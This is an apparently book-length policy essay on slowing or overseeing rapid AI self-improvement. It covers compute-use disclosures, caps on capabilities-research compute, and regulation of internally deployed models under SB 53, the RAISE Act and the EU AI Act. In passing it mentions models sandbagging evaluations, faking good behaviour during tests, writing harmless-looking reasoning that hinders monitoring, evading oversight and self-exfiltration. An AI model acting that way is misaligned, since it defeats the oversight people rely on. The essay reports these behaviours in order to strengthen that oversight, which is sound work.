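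According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. A capability index would register gains from reinforcement learning, and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring would directly address Pachocki's concern about oversight. Measuring the research speed-up comes closest to detecting a software-driven takeoff, because the speed-up could increase before the more capable successor model exists.

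The speed-up is also the hardest of the three to measure precisely enough for a legal trigger. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a confidential version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and that the company thought the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A rule that took effect at exactly two would have depended on a difference of 0.03, when METR could only place the speed-up between about 1.3 and 3.

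The answer also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed. If progress were twice as fast as before, models would improve in that time by as much as they previously did in nearly eight months.

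## Reporting how a developer's compute is used

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how much one company had sped up, and most of its best evidence stayed secret. A company can measure how its chips are used much more often, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can record which job uses each hour of chip time. A regulator that received a summary every two weeks would soon learn that a laboratory had moved half its chips from serving customers to research, even if the laboratory had bought no new chips and started no large training run.

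Some developers like the idea of reporting how their compute is used. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The fullest accounting procedure so far is Dean and Larsen's, published in November 2026. They released it quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

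### From a log of jobs to a table of percentages

The procedure starts with a database in which the company logs every workload it runs, in GPU-hours. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What else the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
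| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, the transcript if the company may keep it, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The same details, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, the transcript if the company may keep it, and the workloads being monitored |

The links between jobs matter because agents now start many of the jobs. If an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a training script, the agent might launch forty test runs, some of which start further agents. The links let an auditor trace all these jobs back to one research project. Without them, the log would hold dozens of separate jobs, some of which would look like ordinary office use of a chatbot.

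The company then has to convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, so that it can add them up. The conversion ratio is a matter of judgement, since a newer chip may be three times as fast as an H100 at one kind of calculation and twice as fast at another. For example, a company with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips might do all its research on the newer ones. Research then takes 67% of its compute if it counts each newer chip as two H100s, and 75% if it counts each as three. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

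Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips to replace failed ones, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. Without a figure for idle chips, a company could omit part of its fleet from the report and nobody could tell from the percentages.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result, and a second version in which the company has shifted compute away from capabilities research:

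| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted toward capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

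The compute counted toward capabilities includes compute used for customer work that the company later trains on, because that work also improves the next model. A developer that trained on most of its customers' conversations would therefore have a much higher total than one would expect from its research budget.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure like this every two weeks. Each one would also explain the method, estimate the error rate, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research. The company would pick these projects at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

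Thirty samples are enough to catch a large deception but not a small one. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 samples would come from it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the true figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Repeated disclosures improve the odds. Over six months, 13 reports would contain 390 samples, enough to give a 98% chance of catching even a 1% deception. These figures hold only if the descriptions are accurate and the reader can recognise capabilities research.

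An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move to financial filings or a regulation with strong penalties. They expect legal liability to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

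### What counts as capabilities research

The procedure requires separating capabilities research from other work, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. Their broad definition covers any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experimenting with algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running any internal inference that supports these activities.

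*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a fuller definition, which is meant to have three properties. Cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The definition should still work when companies relabel or rearrange their activities to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how useful the activity is.

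Westover and Sheffield point out that a definition of capabilities research that counted everything an AI company does would pass all three tests. They propose a narrower one so that companies could use the rest of their compute to improve safety and the public would still have access to AI models. Public access spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" and counting that work as capabilities research too.

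They prefer to overcount in doubtful cases. If a useful project is wrongly excluded, the company can do more work of the same kind without it being counted, whereas counting a harmless project uses up some of the company's allowance. They also consider activities that use very little compute too small to matter.

Reinforcement learning is a good test of any definition because it combines inference, in which the model attempts tasks, with training on the results. Dean and Larsen count the attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents, and divide that category by purpose. A report that separated only training from inference would therefore not distinguish much of a laboratory's reinforcement learning from ordinary uses of its models. Under either definition, a run that makes a model better at mathematics or programming is capabilities research.

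A run that only teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons has a better case for exemption as narrow safety work. But a developer may train for refusals and programming skill in the same run. If the developer can't separate the compute used for each, erring toward overcounting means counting the whole run.

Compute used by internal coding agents also has to be classified by the purpose of the work. An agent that repairs the billing system and an agent that rewrites training code may run the same model on the same chips. An auditor can tell them apart if the log records which research jobs each agent launched. But an agent that only advises a researcher on which experiment to try next may launch no jobs, so the auditor would have to read the transcript to classify its work. The amount of compute these agents use is growing quickly as researchers hand more work to them.

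The broad definition does the most harm to safety research that also improves models. In the trial described earlier, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. That is safety research, but a method that brings out more of a strong model's ability would also make that model more useful. Dean and Larsen's wording classes such work as capabilities research. A company with a limited allowance would then have to choose between this research and its next commercial model, and would often choose the latter.

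The classification would hardly matter for a project as small as that trial, which used about $18,000 of compute, or 9,000 chip-hours at $2 each. A fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025 provides that much in less than half a minute. Classification would become a problem when safety researchers needed to train or retrain a frontier model.

Ignoring small jobs is riskier for capabilities work, though. Barnett's study found that some very valuable past inventions took little compute to discover. If a definition treats small experiments as negligible, reports could therefore omit an important idea and show its effects only when the laboratory applied it at scale.

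### Anthropic's September 2026 measures

Anthropic published its measures on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. In a separate public statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). A joint slowdown would need figures that developers could compare, and Anthropic described its methods in enough detail for other laboratories to copy them.

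Anthropic also released a snapshot of its own figures for the three measures, including compute allocation. The most widely reported figure was the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude was leading, which PyTorchKR gives as 26%. "Leading" is a stronger claim than "helping", and Wheatley explains that the company is watching for a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that makes the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

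The allocation measure can add to that number by showing how much compute the AI-led projects used. If AI led 26% of the research projects but those projects used 5% of the research compute, people would still be deciding how to use nearly all of it. If they used half, AI would have far more influence over what the laboratory learned. A regulator who received both measures could tell these situations apart if the company broke down its research compute by who led the work.

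Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, and it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor those numbers. The record of outside checking is mixed so far. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety in its autumn assessment, but Anthropic dropped that part.

### What a report can detect on fixed hardware

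A reporting rule by itself does not restrict how a company uses its chips. For the laboratory that buys nothing for six months, the rule's value depends on where the capability gains come from. If the laboratory raises the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 20% to 66%, the first or second report after the change will show it. If the share stays at 66% and its researchers find a training method that is three times as efficient, the reports will not reflect the gain.

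Compute-use reports therefore show changes in how much compute a developer uses for research, but not in how much progress that compute produces. A regulator would have to read them alongside capability scores. A jump in scores with no change in research compute would suggest that methods had improved, as one would expect at the start of a software-driven takeoff.

The main case for starting with reports is that other rules depend on them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a developer can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A law might require approval before large training runs, or bar a company from using its newest model in its own research. To enforce either rule, an inspector has to establish what all the company's chips are doing, including those supposedly used for other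 work.

Lifland also argues that rules should both delay training runs and slow software progress, because a delay alone would create the same kind of overhang as a loss limit. A report on research compute would at least show outsiders how much developers were experimenting during the delay.

Reports could also make a voluntary slowdown more credible. A company that promises to do less capabilities research currently has no good way to prove to competitors that it is keeping the promise. Dean and Larsen hope that verified figures would let one company slow down first and others follow. They add that if a legislature later imposed a limit, it could write the law faster because companies would already have built and tested the accounts. I expect competitors would need a good deal of reassurance before they gave up any research because of the percentages a rival reported.

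### A cap on the research share

A cap goes beyond reporting by limiting how a developer may use its compute. The simplest version is in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, with a minimum amount for outside customers. Dean and Larsen propose a milder cap, under which each company keeps capabilities research below a fixed percentage of its compute.

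The effect of such a limit depends on how fast the company adds chips. If the company in the example disclosure has 100 units of compute and uses 66 for capabilities research, a 20% cap cuts that research to 20 units, a reduction of about 70%. If the company then triples its total compute to 300 units, the same cap allows 60 units for capabilities research, or 91% of the original amount. These figures don't include any gains in efficiency.

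Compute would not take long to triple at recent rates. The forecasting model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that compute grows about 180% a year, or to 2.8 times its previous total. At that rate, a company would regain its old amount of research compute in about 14 months under a 20% cap and about 17 months under a 15% cap.

Better methods shorten the time further. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, a laboratory with 91% of its old research compute could after one year run more than five times as many experiments at the old level of capability. The cap might slow the efficiency gains, and experiments on newer models would need more compute, so the real advantage would be smaller.

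Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

The cap would slow progress more if research compute has caused much of the recent speed-up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80%. It argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so some of the speed-up comes from the added compute. Its formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, a 70% cut in research compute would reduce the pace of progress by about 42%.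 AI that made the company's research labour 2.7 times as productive would offset the cut.

### A share or an absolute amount

An absolute cap on research compute does not rise as the company grows. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total research compute as the first of several layers of restriction. It argues that token taxes, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training all have serious drawbacks when governments use them alone.

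With compute growing 2.8-fold a year, the two kinds of cap soon diverge. The table gives capabilities-research compute as a percentage of its level before the cap:

| Rule | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, research share stays at 66% | 100% | 280% | 784% |
| Share cap of 20% | 30% | 85% | 238% |
| Absolute cap at the same starting amount | 30% | 30% | 30% |

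After two years, the absolute cap would leave the company only 2.6% of its compute for capabilities research. Companies would strongly oppose this limit, and some would stop buying chips that they could use only to serve customers. Even this cap would restrict research less as methods improved. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, then after about eight months 30% of the old research compute could do as much work as all of it did before.

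On a cluster that has stopped growing, capping the share of compute that goes to a given use is the same as capping the amount. Limits on chip purchases would therefore make a share cap much more durable. Purchase limits don't restrict how a laboratory uses the chips it already has, so a share cap would also complement them.

A share cap also preserves the existing order of companies by compute. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a 20% cap would have let OpenAI use the equivalent of about 348,000 H100s for research and SpaceXAI about 123,000. A cap of 200,000 H100-equivalents for every company would have been 11% of OpenAI's fleet and 33% of SpaceXAI's, so SpaceXAI would probably prefer it to the share cap.

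Companies could evade the two caps in different ways. A company can meet a share cap by enlarging its total compute instead of cutting research. The company with 66 units of research out of 100 could comply with a 20% cap by merging with a cloud business that had 230 units serving customers. An absolute cap prevents this but gives companies a reason to split research among affiliates, so the law would have to count affiliates' research together. An absolute cap also depends more on the conversion ratio between chips. If the agreed ratio understates a new chip's speed by half, a company that does all its research on that chip gets twice the permitted amount.

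A share cap can also increase a company's revenue. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers receive 52% of the compute after the shift, up from 21%. If demand is strong enough to use that compute, the company earns more and can buy more chips, which lets it do more research under the same share cap.

Some researchers would restrict which models a company may use for research rather than how much compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think compute caps are about as good as such restrictions or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and delaying the use of new models has longer-term benefits.

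### Misclassified work and missing compute

According to Lifland, an auditor must check both that the compute in a company's log went where the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Even a perfect audit of the log would not reveal a cluster that the company had rented through another firm.

A company can misclassify its compute use without anyone conspiring to do so. A team that knows compute for capabilities research is scarce will describe its project as evaluation or product work if it plausibly can, and a manager can agree with that description without lying. Dean and Larsen consider this one of the most likely ways for the figures to be wrong. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is not relabelling research in this way.

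Their other main worry is research run on outside compute. A laboratory's engineers might use a competitor's public model to write training code. The competitor would log the work as serving a customer, and the laboratory may log nothing. Both companies' records could be accurate, yet neither would show the work as capabilities research. Lifland describes a related trick in which a company's own public model does research for an apparent customer, who then passes the results back to the company.

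These problems are manageable when a report carries no consequences, since a company gains little by claiming 60% when the truth is 66%. Under a cap, each misreported percentage point would let a company do a great deal more research. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have that incentive. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules.

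An error of that size matters more when the cap is strict. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 66% of its compute for research might be using 72%, which is 9% more than it reports. A company that reports 20% might be using 26%, which is 30% more, and one that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more. On a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, 6% is about 71,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks at 40% of their rated speed.

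The 6% error estimate comes from the proposal itself, and no auditor has tried to achieve that accuracy at a frontier laboratory. A legislature could allow for the error by setting the legal cap below the level it wants. To keep true research compute under 20%, it would set the cap at 14%, which would also hold honest companies to 14%. Physical checks at data centres could reduce this margin by showing how many chips exist and roughly how heavily they are used.

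### Secrecy and commercial confidentiality

Competitors can learn about a company's plans and finances from even a short table of percentages. A rise in research compute may mean that a new model is coming. Competitors can also combine figures for customer compute with published revenue to estimate roughly what the company earns per chip. Shorter reporting periods let them date a change of plan more precisely.

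The logs behind the table are far more sensitive. They would point to the code and datasets for every experiment, including the failures, so anyone who stole the database would have a guide to years of research. An auditor needs access to at least part of the database. Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment suggest that companies would strongly resist publishing anything close to the raw records. Broad percentages seem easier to share, since Anthropic chose to publish its compute allocation.

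Customers also have confidential information, and some have agreements that the AI company will keep no copy of their text. Dean and Larsen's log therefore leaves out those customers' transcripts. An auditor would know the account, the model and the number of tokens, but not what the customer was doing, so such an account would be a convenient place to hide research. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper with a first design for checking compute use between parties that distrust each other, treats the privacy of AI users as one of the most important properties of its system.

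One compromise is for developers to tell the government more than they tell the public. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider the distribution of compute relatively easy for companies to track. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. Meanwhile, outside researchers can make estimates from public sources.

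Industry totals protect companies, but they hide which one has changed how it uses its compute. If five equally large laboratories each devoted 20% of their compute to capabilities research and one of them moved to 66%, the industry figure would rise from 20% to about 29%. The public would know that research had increased, and the other four laboratories would know that the increase was not their own, but only the regulator would know which laboratory to contact. That may be enough for a rule meant to catch a fast takeoff, as long as the regulator receives each company's figures at the same two-week interval and has staff who can act on them.

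## Overseeing models used inside the company that built them

A compute report can show that a laboratory has moved chips into research, but not which model is doing that research, how capable it is or who checks its work. Most AI laws don't require developers to make their fullest disclosure about a model until they release it.

A model that does AI research has effects as soon as the company starts using it internally, because it writes code, runs experiments and produces training data for its successor. Review at release is early enough for a toaster, which can't hurt its buyers before it is sold. But if the laboratory in the imagined six months uses a research model to improve its next models, a review at release comes after that model has done this work, and possibly after the company has replaced it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem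 to product-safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers' use.

Models can be more dangerous inside the company that built them than outside it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal research agent may also be able to read the company's code, launch training runs and call on other models, whereas a public chatbot can't change its maker's production systems.

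### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anthropic's staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. At the announcement, only a small group of cybersecurity partners got access. Anthropic did not plan a general release, on the grounds that the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws would help attackers. A duty that began at general release might therefore never have applied to the model.

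Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely. The review included tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation to hide what it can do. Outsiders can't easily judge whether 24 hours was enough. Delaney and colleagues also report that Anthropic had accidentally trained Mythos Preview and two other models on their own written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which makes it harder to monitor, and Anthropic was unsure how much the accident had changed Mythos Preview's behaviour. A regulator would want to know about such a fault while the company is using the model in its codebase.

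OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, although OpenAI may have been using it for longer. The gap between internal use and release has tended to shrink as competition has sped up releases, but Delaney and colleagues argue that it could grow again, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research would also help any competitor who could buy access to it.

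### What the laws require now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so their public transparency reports come with external release. But both also place four duties on large frontier developers that apply earlier:

- The developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
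- The developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally".
- It must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule".
- Its incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Showing that European Union law covers these models takes more legal argument. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under one of its recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would therefore cover most models used for real work inside a company in the EU, since such work usually means connecting the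 model to tools and infrastructure. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that a company using a model to speed up its own commercial development could not rely on that exemption. No court has tested the point.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They must also protect against insiders and against models copying themselves to outside systems, and tell the Commission's AI Office how a model has been used to develop or evaluate other models.

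| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report on internal use | Summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same | No fixed interval; update when the model's capabilities change materially |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
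| How the regulator learns who is covered | No register | Large developers register and renew every two years | Developers notify the Commission |

California also protects employees who report safety concerns and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's act. This difference matters more for internal models than for public ones, because employees may be the only people who know that an internal model exists and is misbehaving.

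### Where the January 2026 comparison found gaps

Neither state defines "extensively". A company could take it to mean use by most of its staff, use by many agents at once, or use for work it depends on. A model may start as an experiment with twenty researchers and spread from team to team without anyone ever deciding to use it extensively.

Internal models also change without new version numbers. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, training it further on company data and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer set its own test for a substantial modification, and the EU code lets the developer decide whether a change undermines its earlier safety argument.

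Regulators can't easily check the information companies give them. California and New York get summaries but not the underlying test results, and they have no power to send in an independent tester. In Europe, the detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market, so for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mostly sees a general description of the company's procedures. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the state laws require a company to follow the safety plan it publishes but set no minimum standard for the plan.

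A stronger power to demand information would solve only part of this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials have to know that a model exists before they can ask for it. The bill punishes non-compliance by blocking deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody, so that penalty would do little to deter a company that never released its best model.

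Regulators in other industries begin oversight before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans before they test a medicine on people.

### What a useful report contains

Two papers from April 2026 try to specify what the laws leave open. Delaney and colleagues designed a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU together. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the questions a developer should answer. The two overlap a good deal, and a report that drew on both would look like this:

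| Part of the report | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; how far the model is ahead of the company's public models; the share of internal inference it receives |
| Users and uses | Roughly how many staff have access and how senior they are; the tasks the model does; how long it runs without human steering |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, logs and access limits; how hard the company has tried to defeat them; whether the model's written reasoning can still be trusted |
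| Governance | Forbidden uses; who responds to a warning sign; recent incidents; how often the company reviews its policies |
| Remaining risk | The argument that internal use is acceptably safe, the strongest objections to that argument, and how uncertain the company is |

A few of the suggested measures are directly relevant to a software-driven takeoff. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies report how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with experiments that people did. They also suggest comparing spending on inference for AI research with researchers' salaries. Based on figures OpenAI published in September, the median researcher's use of agents would cost about $150,000 over 250 working days at customer prices, and use at the 90th percentile would cost $1.75 million. A company-wide average would hide that spread, so companies should report the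 figure by team.

Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. This number is easy to interpret. If it falls from 90% to 30% in one quarter, the company has handed over a great deal of control, regardless of its benchmark scores. It is one of four priority items that they think would be useful and place little burden on companies. The others are the behaviours a company watches for and its planned response, the capability gap between internal and public models, and the safeguards on internal models.

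For the part on remaining risk, Delaney and colleagues use the tests of means, motive and opportunity. A developer would argue that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm undetected, has no inclination to do it, or would never get the chance. It would make the same case for its own employees, who might misuse or steal the model. The argument from means is most likely to fail over time because each new model is more skilled. Arguments from opportunity depend on monitoring that someone has recently tested by trying to evade it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from motive to matter most in the end, which is worrying because researchers have caught models faking good behaviour during tests.

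They would judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what public AI systems already pose. That standard is sensible for misuse, since there is little point in guarding an ability that anyone can buy. It works less well for a takeoff. If every company's public models improve quickly, each new internal model adds only a little to a rising baseline, and every step could look acceptable in a series of reports. Charnock and colleagues also worry that companies will point to a competitor's weaker controls to show that their own are good enough.

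### How much progress fits between two reports

As AI progress speeds up, a reporting interval that suited the old pace covers more change. METR estimated Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate. A full software-driven takeoff might reach ten times that rate.

| Time that passes | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 days' worth | 1 month's worth |
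| 2 weeks | About 1 month's worth | About 5 months' worth |
| 6 weeks | 3 months' worth | 14 months' worth |
| 3 months | 6 months' worth | 2.5 years' worth |

At twice the old pace, a regulator that gets quarterly reports can still ask for stronger safeguards on the current model, commission an outside test, or warn a legislature that the law needs changing. The model in the report will probably still be close to the company's best. At ten times the old pace, a company would make two and a half years' worth of progress between reports. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, that is about two and a half times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The regulator could still fine a company for something it did last quarter, but an order about a particular model would probably concern one the company had already replaced.

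Reports every two weeks give a regulator more options. Even at ten times the old pace, a regulator that reads each report promptly could restrict which teams use a model, require human approval for certain jobs or pause a research programme. It could not use the reports to prevent the first use of a dangerous model, because periodic reports, however frequent, describe what has already happened.

The regulator's speed also matters. If officials need four weeks to study a report and agree on an order, a change that came just after a quarterly filing gets a response about 17 weeks later. With reports every two weeks, the delay falls to six weeks, four of which are the time officials take to act. Reporting even more often would achieve little unless the agency also became faster.

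The Mythos Preview case shows how easily quarterly reporting can miss the period that matters. If filing dates fall at random, a quarterly report has a 6 in 13 chance (46%) of falling within a given six-week period. If it doesn't, the state first learns of the model from the public announcement. Reporting every two weeks would have produced three reports in those six weeks.

### Reports set off by an event

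The alternative is for a change to trigger the deadline. Delaney and colleagues propose a procedure with three questions. The developer first asks whether an internal system poses more risk than anything it has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes its motives harder to check. If so, the developer asks whether the change undermines its previous safety argument. If it does, the developer sends the regulator an updated argument within 14 days. If the answer to either question is no, the developer asks whether three months have passed since its last report and, if so, files a routine one.

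Under that procedure, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. The report would also have been prompted by a new development, whereas a fixed schedule produces many reports in which little has changed, and officials learn to skim them.

The weakness of event-triggered reporting is that the company decides whether an event has occurred. Suppose a rule requires a report whenever a model gains five points on a capability index, and a laboratory improves its model by one point a week. The laboratory never has to report if it compares each version with the one before, but it must report every five weeks if it compares each version with the last one it reported. The rule should therefore require comparison with the last reported version. Delaney and colleagues keep the quarterly report as a backstop for the same reason, and Charnock and colleagues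 likewise propose a report after any significant change or after 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

The event that triggers oversight also matters. Delaney and colleagues look mainly for a model that is riskier than the company's public ones. Read strictly, this test could miss a laboratory that releases its best model to everyone and then runs a million copies of it on its own research. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it works on AI research, training data, evaluations, safety research or core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They would also have companies report each new use of this kind, even when the overall risk seems unchanged. Their definition fits fixed hardware better, since running more copies of an existing model is one way to make progress without new chips.

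A workable rule would probably combine the two approaches. The developer would give notice before the first internal use of a stronger model, send a few standard numbers every two weeks, and write the full argument every quarter or after a large change. The notice could be one page long. Its purpose is to inform the regulator that the model exists, since officials must know this before they can use any power to request more information.

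Even notice at first internal use may come too late in some cases. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a duty to give notice when staff began using the models for work would have missed it. For hacking and similar skills, a rule has to require notice before testing.

### Assessors inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company writes about its internal models, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on the record. That seems too hopeful when a report could delay a company's most valuable project, so someone other than the developer needs to check the evidence behind the report.

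David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential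 information and ask for a delay.

An assessor already working inside the company can notice a change within days, without first negotiating access. This largely removes the problem of reporting intervals, as long as the assessor is allowed to tell somebody, so the companies' remaining rights to redact and delay reports matter. Redaction removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and it will be unclear what counts as a "narrow" redaction until the two sides have disagreed about a particular paragraph. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a four-week delay would cover about nine months' worth of progress at the old pace.

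Both problems concern publication, so they would matter much less if the assessor could send an unredacted warning to a government agency on the same day. A legislature could create that right without making any trade secrets public. It would also have to make the assessor's place permanent, because these assessors are there by agreement with the companies, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

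*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Because the developers hire them, these auditors are more like a company's accountant than a bank examiner, and their effectiveness depends heavily on who can dismiss them and who reads their findings.

### California's November recommendations

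California's November 18 proposals would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own plans with state standards and independent testing. According to the Governor of California, companies would also have to build verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

California Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. He has told agencies to implement both quickly. California could therefore have qualified testers before it has testing standards for them to apply.

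The most novel proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor *without human input*. A cap that used those words would be easy to avoid, because a laboratory would still have human input if agents did 99% of the research and one engineer approved each training run. Anthropic also has human input, even at its faster pace. A useful cap would have to apply well before human input ends, so it would need a measure of how much of the work people still do.

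### The federal bills

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would have set national rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language to the bill on keeping models contained, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

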